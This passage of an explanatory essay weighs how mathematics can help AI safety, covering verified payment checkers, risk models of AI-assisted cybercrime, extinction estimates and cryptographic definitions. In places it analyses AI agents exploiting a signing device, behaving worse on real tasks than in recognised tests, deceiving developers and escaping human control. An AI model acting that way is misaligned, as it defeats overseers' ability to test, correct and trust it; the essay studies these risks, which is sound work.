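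Suppose the team instead proves the similar-sounding claim that the signing key never leaves the device. If the device signs whatever it receives and the agent can send it requests, the agent can get valid signatures without stealing the key. Both proofs are correct, but the company still loses its money because one team proved something weaker than the other assumed. The 2018 paper describes finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge of this approach.

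Combining two copies of the same verified program can also fail. If the company gives a second office its own checker, each can release up to $10,000 a day in unsigned payments, or $20,000 together. Having the checkers share one running total isn't enough either. If the total is $5,000 and both read it at the same moment, each can approve another $5,000, bringing the total to $15,000. The original proof assumed that the checker handled one request at a time.

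Sometimes each part depends on the other. The checker may rely on a database to keep track of which signatures somebody has already used, while the database relies on the checker to report them correctly. Proving that each part works if the other does is not enough, because both could fail together. Engineers can avoid this circularity by proving that both parts start out correct, and that if both have been correct so far, each will be correct at the next step.

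The same approach can include a neural network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from a safety property of the whole system and derives a specification for the network from it. A verifier checks that the network meets the specification. Engineers separately prove that the system is safe with any network that meets the specification.

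In the simple case of the two-unit network, suppose the specification is that the output must equal the mismatch between the invoice and the order, and that the surrounding software holds any invoice with an output above 0.05. Then no invoice with a mismatch above 0.05 can get through. If the company replaces the network, it has to verify the new one but can keep the proof about the surrounding software.

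But that proof starts with two numbers, which in practice a language model would have to read from the documents. If it reads $9,000 as $900, the small network will correctly calculate the mismatch between the wrong amounts. The company would also need a proof about the language model to rule out such errors.

Ladner and Althoff hope to verify language models one layer at a time. The proofs can be combined only if each one covers everything that the earlier layers could produce. Verifiers can't yet track that set through a whole model, so Ladner and Althoff construct a separate set for each layer from the internal states that reworded sentences produce there. If another rewording produces a state outside a layer's set, the guarantee for that layer doesn't apply to that rewording.

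## Can the chance of a catastrophe be calculated?

The payments company can use tests and proofs to learn how its own software behaves. Whether AI agents will bankrupt a company this year also depends on how many criminals try to exploit them, which defences the criminals meet, and how much money they can move before somebody notices. Analysts combine these factors in a risk model, a diagram of the steps from a cause to a harm, with a probability or frequency for each step. They can compare a model of fraud with the frauds that happen, but nobody can make that comparison for human extinction. Most of the estimates people quote for extinction don't come from a risk model.

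### Building a risk model

Engineers draw these diagrams in two directions. An event tree starts with a triggering event, such as a forged invoice arriving, and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Suppose criminals send the company 1,000 forged invoices a year. The agent accepts 10% of them, and a checking program passes 10% of those that the agent accepts. The second figure must refer only to forgeries that have already fooled the agent, since these are probably the better ones. The analyst can then multiply the two probabilities without assuming that the failures are independent, and finds that 1% of forgeries succeed. If each success costs $10,000, the expected loss is

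1,000 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $100,000 a year.

Analysts can easily forget that the probability of each step depends on the steps before it, and the mistake matters more on a longer path. Multiplying an 80% chance of success across ten steps gives an attacker only an 11% chance of completing them all. But an attacker who has completed nine steps is probably skilled, which raises the chance of completing the tenth. An analyst who splits a path into more and more steps without raising the later probabilities can make almost any disaster look unlikely.

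Where data are missing, experts have to estimate the figures. In a Delphi study, a common form of expert elicitation, the experts answer alone, discuss their answers and reasons, and then answer again alone. They may give a lowest and a highest plausible value as well as a best guess, and say how confident they are that the true value lies in that range.

The analyst can use a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the ranges for the factors into a range for the result. A computer picks a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the products shows how uncertain the result is.

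With three factors, a pocket calculator is enough. Suppose each of the company's factors could be ten times too high or ten times too low. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, so each factor can shift the base-10 logarithm of the loss by 1 in either direction. If the errors are independent and have similar spreads, their variances add, and the combined spread is

√(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3 ≈ 1.73.

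The loss is therefore uncertain by a factor of 10^√3, or about 54, in either direction, so it could be anything from about $1,900 to $5.4 million a year.

If the experts share one error, perhaps because they all relied on the same report about how skilled fraudsters are, then all three factors are too high or too low together. Their logarithms shift by a total of 3, so the loss is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, from $100 to $100 million, which is everything the company has. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 280. The experts' ranges are the same in all three cases, and only the assumed correlation between their errors differs.

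Uncertainty also raises the mean. Suppose each tenfold range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, and the logarithms follow independent bell curves. The median loss is still $100,000, but the mean is roughly $1.9 million because a small share of the simulated results are enormous. An analyst who only multiplies the best guesses will miss this higher mean. It depends heavily on the upper ends of the ranges, where experts usually have the least evidence.

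### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk, published models of AI-assisted cybercrime built in this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, which is meant to support claims such as "if an AI model scores above X on this test, we are 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. The simplest is an amateur redirecting the payment on a genuine invoice, and the most sophisticated is espionage by a leading state.

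Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. The researchers work out the chance of success by choosing the relevant steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and assuming that the attacker must complete every one. They ask for the probability that each step succeeds, given that the previous one did.

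They begin with a baseline in which criminals get no real help from AI. Setting this baseline takes a lot of judgement. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, the researchers estimate that 700 "affiliates" carry out attacks with software from larger gangs, and treat 200 of these as skilled groups of about ten people. They assume that 40% of the groups target companies of the right size, 40% of those both steal and lock data, and 29% of those that do both break in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

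They estimated the number of attempts per group per year in three ways: 150 from the groups' working hours, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep a group together. They settled on 200. The second estimate assumes three or four successful attacks a year per person, ten people per group, and a 10% success rate. However, some of the data behind it count successes per affiliate, and the model treats each affiliate as a whole group when it counts attackers. If those successes are per group, they shouldn't be multiplied by ten, and the estimate falls to about 35. A tenfold error in one factor is therefore quite realistic.

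To add AI to the models, the researchers used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They asked experts how each factor would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. For the ransomware model, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, giving a range and reasons for every estimate. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

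Those nine experts covered only the model of ransomware at smaller companies. For the other eight models, the AI system Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the experts, playing five roles, including malware analyst and threat intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for the amateur with the invoice. No single factor was the main cause across the models. In the other two, espionage and ransomware at large companies, the expected damage fell, partly because Claude predicted that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, and perhaps mislead them, rather than help. Claude also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even when the best guess stays the same, so part of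 the apparent fall is a side effect of the method.

For the one model that both estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the factors, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times Claude's. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

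Eight of the nine results therefore depend on an estimator that, in the only direct comparison, gave much lower totals than people did. The models also leave out any improvement in companies' defences. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and publish them partly so that others can find the errors. It is easier to dispute SaferAI's figure of 350 attempts a year than a statement that the risk is "significant".

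### What the models leave open

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to find out what it would take to make such models reliable. Their September 2026 paper draws on five research traditions: engineering risk assessment, the study of AI catastrophes, methods for estimating cybersecurity losses, Bayesian networks, and work on "red lines" such as the ban on chemical weapons. They think none is enough alone. Engineering methods, for instance, depend on people being able to list the ways a system might fail, while researchers on AI catastrophes have produced detailed scenarios but few ways to assign them probabilities.

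The paper compares two leading approaches. SaferAI models particular attacks from beginning to end. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to help set and measure limits on risk. In such a network, the probability of each factor depends on the factors that directly influence it, and evidence about one factor changes the probabilities of others. SaferAI also turns its models into Bayesian networks, but the second approach represents the wider situation, including defences, and calculates the chance that a threat will cross a limit at which somebody must act.

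A Bayesian network can quickly become too large to fill in. A yes-or-no factor with ten yes-or-no influences needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who respond to each other.

Extra detail makes any model harder to get right. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten factors has 45. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justified much complexity. They suggested building several simpler models with different assumptions and comparing where their answers differ.

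No model includes every route to harm. The participants thought that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptable.

The baseline will also become harder to find. Once criminals use AI routinely, no recent records will show what they could do without it, so researchers may have to recruit people for randomised trials and compare their success with and without AI. Such trials can test single steps of a model, such as a prediction that AI doubles a novice's chance of breaking into a network, but not the model's estimate of yearly damage.

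### The lesson from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers faced many of these problems in the 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used event trees and fault trees to estimate the risk from American reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that Stephen Hanauer, one of the officials involved, had wondered beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study's press release put the yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion for someone living near a plant.

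After a senior congressman expressed misgivings, the Commission appointed a group of outside experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The data were often inadequate, and some of the statistical methods were wrong.

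The study had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once, and this could have made its estimates too low. But it had not accounted for operators improvising, as they did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and that omission could have made the estimates too high. On the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

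The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study understated the risk by a factor of less than four at most, and probably overstated it. Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established. That experience was a record without meltdowns, and the rule of three gives the lowest limit such a record can put on the risk. Claiming a risk below that limit requires trust in the model.

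In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, but it still supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use it to compare designs and rank possible accidents where the data were good enough, but they could not base decisions mainly on the study's probabilities.

The study's rankings had already proved useful in identifying small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the Commission's priorities did not adequately reflect this. On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the Commission's announcement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Although the study had not predicted that accident, it had drawn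 attention to accidents of that kind.

Nuclear engineers could count how often many of their pumps and valves failed. SaferAI has much less data on the steps of an attack, and the AI systems it assesses change within months. The Lewis group recommended avoiding absolute probabilities without adequate data, and SaferAI probably doesn't have enough data to justify its totals. Its comparisons, such as which step of an attack AI makes easiest, may still help companies decide what to defend first, although errors in the estimates can change these rankings too.

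### Comparing the result with a limit

Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build risk models and independent experts audit them. Before certifying a system for use, regulators would compare the results with a tolerance threshold, the highest risk that society will accept. Aviation already has such thresholds. Murray and colleagues cite the American limit of less than one per billion flight hours for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely.

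A threshold needs a rule for uncertain estimates. If the limit for the payments company were an expected loss of $1 million a year, its median estimate of $100,000 would pass, but its mean of $1.9 million would fail, and so would the upper end of its range. A developer who could choose which figure to use after seeing the results would choose the median. The regulator would also have to decide how correlated to assume the experts' errors are, since that assumption alone can move the upper end from $5.4 million to $100 million.

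Current AI rules in the EU, California and New York describe how severe a harm must be to be covered, but none sets a maximum probability for it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models must model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on any. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

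Insurance may be a more practical place to start. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer can use its records of the people and property it covers to estimate what a particular attack would cost, even if it has little idea how likely the attack is. It could also estimate what it would owe if every payment agent built on one AI model failed on the same day, and might then decide to cover fewer companies that use the same model. The exercise is not possible for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money.

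### What people say about extinction

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The software engineer Jake Gold reports and objects to the remark in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist on MAISI's scientific advisory panel, is too uncertain to argue for any particular position, but he mentions in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that in some circles a 30% chance within five years is not an extreme view. If the risk were constant, 10% in ten years would mean about 1% a year, and 30% in five years about 7% a year.

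Surveys reach people who haven't chosen to work on AI safety. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 5% isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's figure, because the question covered more than extinction and set no deadline.

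In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well on short-term questions, forecast existential risks and tried to persuade one another. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. The two groups' forecasts hardly moved closer after months of debate.

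Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. The experts' forecast was closer, which counts in their favour, but people can predict AI's capabilities well and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

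### A classification without probabilities

In their 2025 taxonomy, Tsimerman and Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, instead sort extinction scenarios into classes, with examples of each. They present the scenarios as possibilities that people can work to avoid, and they hope that describing them publicly will build support for prevention.

Such a classification is useful because different classes need different remedies. Controls on who can use dangerous systems may stop a terrorist group, but they won't stop a system from deceiving the company that built it. The classification may also help someone who finds one scenario far-fetched see that the objection doesn't apply to another.

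Classifying scenarios can also help with completeness. The Lewis group thought it conceptually impossible for fault trees and event trees to include everything. But if researchers define classes by yes-or-no questions, such as whether any person intended the deaths, every scenario belongs to a class, even if nobody has imagined it. Researchers can still overlook the most important scenario if its class looks harmless.

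Classes also make it possible to check whether estimates are consistent. Suppose someone gives a 4% chance of extinction through deliberate use of AI and a 3% chance through loss of control. If the classes can't overlap, the total chance of extinction must be at least 7%, so a total of 5% is a mistake. If a scenario can belong to both, the combined chance for the two classes can be anywhere from 4% to 7%, so 5% is acceptable. The taxonomy doesn't help determine whether 4% was a sensible estimate.

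### Should anyone give a number?

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn others about them, but objects to the public use of made-up probabilities. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one. Many people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate like an epidemiologist's forecast, but epidemiologists have earlier outbreaks to study.

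Part of the difficulty is what statisticians call the reference-class problem. To estimate a probability from past cases, you need a class of similar cases, and for AI the estimate depends almost entirely on which class you choose. The risk looks low if AI is grouped with earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, and higher if it is compared to a more capable species, since humans have wiped out many less capable ones. Our long survival is weak evidence too. People have existed for about 300,000 years, so the rule of three would put the yearly chance of extinction below about one in 100,000, but almost all of those years passed without AI. Survival is also the only outcome we could have observed, because extinction would have left no one to record it.

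A common reply is that people can't avoid probabilities, because their decisions imply them. Suppose a safeguard costs the payments company $1 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of losing $100 million. On average, the safeguard pays for itself if the chance without it is above 2%. A company that refuses to estimate the chance must still decide whether to buy the safeguard. If it cares only about average losses, not buying amounts to betting that the chance is below 2%.

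This argument is sound, but the decision shows only whether the company thinks the probability is above or below 2%, so it doesn't justify announcing a figure of 1.3%. A company that couldn't survive the loss might buy the safeguard even at a much lower probability. People disagree about how to value the loss from extinction as well as how likely it is, so their support for a law doesn't show what probability they assign to extinction.

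Stating a range, as Hubinger in effect does with "greater than 10%", answers part of Gold's objection. The company should buy the safeguard if the chance of the loss is above 2%. It should therefore buy it if it thinks the chance is between 3% and 20%, but not if it thinks the chance is between 0.1% and 1%. A range of 0.5% to 10% includes 2%, so the company should look for evidence about whether the chance is higher than that.

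The worry about false authority is harder to answer, because caveats tend to get lost. Lewis and colleagues found that the executive summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*, by far its most widely read part, did not stress the uncertainties enough and that people had misused it in arguments about reactors. That summary was at least based on a model. But avoiding numbers can also mislead, since one listener may take "a serious risk" to mean one in 1,000 and another may take it to mean one in two. It is probably fairest to present such an estimate as a personal belief, give a range, and explain the reasons, since the reasons are all that anyone else can examine.

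### What mathematics can add

Mathematicians can check whether a set of probability estimates is consistent. Grace and colleagues asked another randomly chosen group of researchers about a narrower event, extinction or severe loss of power because humans could not control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% when the question covered AI causing the same outcome in any way. Different people answered the two questions, so each person may have been consistent. But the two medians can't both be right, because the broader event includes the narrower one and must be at least as likely. The wording of the narrower question may have made disaster easier to imagine.

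Someone whose probabilities are inconsistent can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an insurer gives a 5% chance that AI agents will shut down a national payment system, and a 10% chance that they will do so by making unauthorised payments. At those odds, it would accept $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if agents shut down the system in any way, and pay $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if they do it through unauthorised payments. If there is no shutdown, neither ticket pays out, and the insurer loses $5. If unauthorised payments cause a shutdown, the two payouts cancel and it still loses $5. If agents shut down the system another way, it owes another $100 and loses $105.

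Mathematicians can also calculate with ranges. One path to extinction might have three steps: developers build a system capable of killing everyone, the system escapes human control, and people fail to stop it. If someone estimates that each step has a 10% to 50% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the probability of the whole path is between 0.1³ and 0.5³, or 0.1% and 12.5%. This range holds however the errors in the three estimates are related.

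If the experts gave each step an overall probability of 10% without considering the others, the chance of all three could be anything from zero to 10%. Multiplying to get 0.1% would assume that the steps are independent, which they almost certainly aren't. A mathematician can show how much an estimate depends on such an assumption, and which range would be most useful to narrow.

The range of 0.1% to 12.5% includes the superforecasters' 0.38%, the experts' 3% and part of Hubinger's "greater than 10%", so it can't settle the disagreement between them. It also covers only one path, and other paths could push the total above 12.5% but can't bring it below 0.1%. Narrowing the range would require evidence that calculation can't supply about the steps themselves, such as how reliably people can stop a system that has escaped their control.

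## Do the arguments for recruiting mathematicians hold up?

The recruiters claim that AI safety lacks exact definitions and that mathematicians can supply them. This is a larger task than checking probabilities for consistency, which would not require thirty visiting professors. Even if the recruiters are right, recruiting mathematicians now is justified only if the definitions will arrive in time, AI cannot produce them alone, and the work does not make AI more dangerous.

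### Would better definitions help?

RESI's founders base much of their case on the history of cryptography. For most of that history, people designed a cipher, others broke it, and the designers patched it. According to *Proofs Probable* in Communications of the ACM, cryptographers did not define what they were doing until 1983, when two graduate students, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, published "Probabilistic Encryption".

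The obvious definition of secure encryption, that an attacker can't recover the message, is too weak. With public-key encryption, anybody can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Suppose a manager uses it to send a payments company either "pay" or "hold". If the same word always produces the same ciphertext (the encrypted version), an attacker can learn the message without decrypting it, by encrypting both words and seeing which result matches.

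Goldwasser and Micali proposed a stronger requirement, semantic security. Whatever an attacker with realistic computing power can work out about a message from its ciphertext, the attacker could have worked out almost as well from the message's length alone. Cryptographers often use an equivalent definition in the form of a game:

- The attacker picks two messages of the same length.
- A referee tosses a fair coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
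- The attacker guesses which message it was.

A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

P(correct guess) − ½.

A scheme is secure if, for every efficient attacker, this advantage shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on as the key length k grows. The attacker who encrypts both words wins every time against a scheme without randomness, so a secure scheme has to use randomness each time it encrypts a message.

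Goldwasser and Micali also built a scheme to meet the definition. Its public key includes a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a 0, the sender squares a random number and keeps the remainder after division by N. To encrypt a 1, the sender multiplies the square by a fixed public number before taking the remainder. The fixed number is chosen so that the result can't be the remainder of any square. With the small primes 7 and 11, N is 77 and the fixed number can be 6. If the random number is 5, a 0 becomes 25 and a 1 becomes 73. Anyone who knows the prime 7 can tell them apart, because only an encrypted 0 leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. The number 25 leaves 4, and 73 leaves 3. For a large N, nobody has published a fast way to tell them apart without the primes.

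An attacker who could win the game against this scheme could therefore solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. The proof does not show that the problem is hard, but it lets users rely on a problem that many people have tried to solve instead of a new cipher that few have examined. *2012 Turing to Goldwasser and Micali* (2013) credits the pair with discovering how closely cryptography is tied to computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

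*Psst—It's The Definition* says the two won the Turing Award mostly for creating the right definition, although it needed further work. One reason is that the definition covers secrecy but not tampering, so their own scheme satisfies it even though an attacker can alter messages. In the example, anyone can turn an encrypted 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0, by multiplying the ciphertext by 6. If 0 means "hold" and 1 means "pay", a fraudster can reverse a decision without being able to read it. Cryptographers did not have good definitions for attackers who tamper with messages until the early 1990s.

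The assumptions can also fail. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that public-key encryption depends on shaky assumptions that AI might break. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The American standards designed to resist quantum computers use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to adopt those standards for their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

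Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt to discoveries, not from an absence of attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is fair. The definition of security stays the same when an assumption fails. Each proof names its assumptions, so engineers can tell which systems they need to rebuild, though they still need a replacement and enough time to install it.

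The payment checker depends on an assumption of this kind, because it protects large payments only if nobody without the key can produce a manager's signature. A future agent may be as good at breaking signature schemes as the models that found these weaknesses.

For AI, researchers would need an equally exact game and an assumption worth trusting. They could write such a game for systems that recognise tests. A referee tosses a coin and gives the agent either a test or a real task. An observer sees what the agent does and guesses which it was. Suppose the observer guesses "real" whenever the agent makes an unauthorised payment and "test" otherwise. If the agent makes one with probability r on real tasks and t in tests, the observer is right with probability

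½r + ½(1 − t) = ½ + ½(r − t).

If no observer can correctly tell tests from real use more than ½ + ε of the time, the failure rate in real use can exceed the rate in tests by at most 2ε.

This would be very useful if ε were as small as it is in cryptography, but nobody has a mathematical reason to think that tests and real tasks are hard to tell apart, only experimental evidence. The AI judge that OpenAI used to compare real and simulated runs picked the real one 57.4% of the time. Even if no observer could do better, ε could be as high as 0.074, and the agent's failure rate could be almost 15 percentage points higher on real tasks than in tests.

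Good definitions of "goal" or "deception" are further away. Levine thinks defining and measuring legibility, steerability and cooperativeness is within reach "with great mathematical effort". He adds that many safety researchers feel these properties lack something essential, and that more ambitious ones use words like "love" and "soul". Some alignment researchers think the hardest part is philosophical, and that a problem can lose its relevance to AI by the time somebody has made it exact enough to solve.

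RESI's founders reply that definitions don't have to come first, because researchers can discover which concept they need by inventing a protocol. They also point out that modern cryptographers made progress by analysing what was possible, not just by studying the ciphers of the time. But cryptographers design the whole system and give its legitimate users a secret that the attacker lacks, whereas nobody designs the inside of a neural network. The cryptography precedent therefore supports RESI's plans for the software and rules around AI better than it supports the hope of defining a network's goals.

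### Can the work arrive in time?

RESI's founders answer the question of whether their approach is fast enough with "It has to be", which only states a need. But they are hopeful because cryptography repeatedly made rapid progress when able people worked on a good question. They also expect AI tools to speed up the work, and they think partial results can improve today's systems before the theory is complete. Cryptography is a mixed precedent, since it took about ten years to get from the first good definition of secrecy to good definitions for tampering.

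Mathematicians have worked on alignment before. In the early 2010s, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued, much as the recruiters do now, that alignment was more a mathematical problem than a programming one. The institute later mostly gave up on completing its technical agenda in time. That was one failure by a small group without AI to help with proofs, so it is weak evidence about a larger effort today.

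It is too early to judge the new institutes by their results. MAISI's first full semester begins in January 2027, and in September RESI had not yet chosen the topics or leaders of its working groups.

A larger nonprofit, Resolution, was set up on the expectation that superintelligence may arrive within a few years. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the foundation confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation. It also argues for haste on the grounds that relevant theory moves at academic speed, while AI developers have tighter feedback loops and more resources.

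Resolution's founders describe their projects as bets, "all of which could fail", and hope that any one success would give people more confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. Having several bets helps less if they would fail for the same reason. If five independent bets each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. If all five depend on finishing before AI companies train a superintelligence, that chance could be close to 10%.

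According to Gowers, Tsimerman accepts that something like an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than a better theory, especially in the short term. But he argues that the problem needs everyone who can help. Levine suggests in a footnote that until there is a sound science of AI, the safest path may be not to build superhuman minds. Neither view is a reason to avoid theory, since a treaty would give theorists more time and few number theorists have experience in diplomacy. But a Fields medallist can attract attention that most campaigners can't, and might do more good by using it to argue for a treaty than by working on theory.

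Gowers offers a calculation to show that even a small contribution would be worthwhile. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million:

0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million.

The calculation is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. However, Gowers presents the figure as a hypothetical and offers no evidence for it. It is also more ambitious than it looks. Mathematicians would have to remove a hundredth of the risk if it is 10%, but more than a quarter if it is 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament.

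To support such a figure, someone would have to estimate the chance that a theory succeeds in time, the chance that developers then use it, and the share of the risk it removes. If all three are 10% and the total risk is 10%, which are also invented figures, the reduction is a hundredth of a percentage point, and the expected number of lives saved falls to 830,000.

Gowers's argument works even with a figure far below 0.1%. If MAISI's first $10 million reduced the probability of extinction by only one in a million, it would save an expected 8,300 lives at about $1,200 each. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the money is wasted unless success is likely, but people campaigning for a treaty could make the same argument, so it is a poor reason to choose mathematics over other work.

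### What is left for people to do?

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach but was far behind Claude by the end. Recruiters therefore have to explain what mathematicians could add to a safety project that already has such a system.

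Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that the group Resolution used AI agents to write a computer-checked proof of resolution of singularities, Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem about shapes with sharp points or crossings. Singular learning theory relies on the theorem because the parameter settings with the lowest error often form such shapes.

Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If its error is a² + b², only one setting is perfect, and the settings with an error below 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.0003. If its error is a²b², every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect. These settings form two crossing lines, and the settings with an error below 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.22, roughly 700 times as large. A learning process that wanders among low-error settings is much more likely to end up in a large region than a small one. Hironaka's theorem lets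 mathematicians rewrite more complicated errors so that they look locally like simple products such as a²b², for which they can calculate the areas.

A researcher at Resolution worked with agents on two plans, a high-level one that people could follow and a 112-page one that broke the existing literature into small steps. The researcher then put one agent in charge of others, which worked through the mathematics and wrote it in Lean. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced a library of about 600,000 lines. Resolution has used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory.

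This is impressive evidence that theorists no longer have to work at the usual pace of academic research. It is weaker evidence that AI can develop a new theory of safety, because the agents were following a proof that mathematicians had known for decades, and a person had decided which theorem was worth pursuing.

A mathematician who writes as alkjash repeats a claim that people now contribute mainly "research taste", the ability to choose the right questions and formalise them well, and adds that nobody has better taste than mathematicians. But AI is improving at this too. In March, Avigad (2026) observed in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that mathematicians had also been proud of their insight, analogies and far-reaching generalisations, and that AI was moving in that direction. RESI plans to use AI agents to generate ideas and test definitions. Levine wrote his invitation with AI collaborators,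 and Claude and GPT generated over 100 pages of open problems during the work. Alkjash also had help from two AI systems in writing the defence of human taste, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it for that reason.

A better argument for keeping people involved, whether or not they have better taste than AI, is that someone has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Lean can check only that the proof is correct. Levine's invented tool for proving inequalities sometimes gives a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind. For a safety theorem, this mistake could be disastrous. Developers can't leave the check to the system whose safety is in question, because it may have misunderstood the goal in the same way, or may benefit from a weak definition.

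Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, wants people to understand the proofs too. He distinguishes a demonstration, which shows a person why a statement is true, from a certificate, which only establishes that it is true. His main example is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the equations of fluid flow. It came with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and Gamburd had found no public report of anyone reading the full text. He wants mathematicians to accept a result only when somebody understands it and can explain it to someone else.

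That standard seems too strict for some safety work. If Lean has checked a proof that the payment checker never releases more than $10,000 a day without a signature, the company needs to understand that claim and its assumptions, but not every line of the proof. Gamburd himself notes that a referee would first ask whether OpenAI's formal statements match the original problem. Understanding the proof matters more for a theory of how networks learn, because researchers will want to know what happens when a real network doesn't quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

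All this supports recruiting some mathematicians, though perhaps not many. If one researcher and a group of agents can do in a week what was once too expensive for almost anyone to attempt, AI safety may need a few dozen people with excellent judgement more than hundreds who are good at proofs. The best reason to invite more is that nobody can reliably identify those few dozen in advance.

### Could recruiting mathematicians make AI more dangerous?

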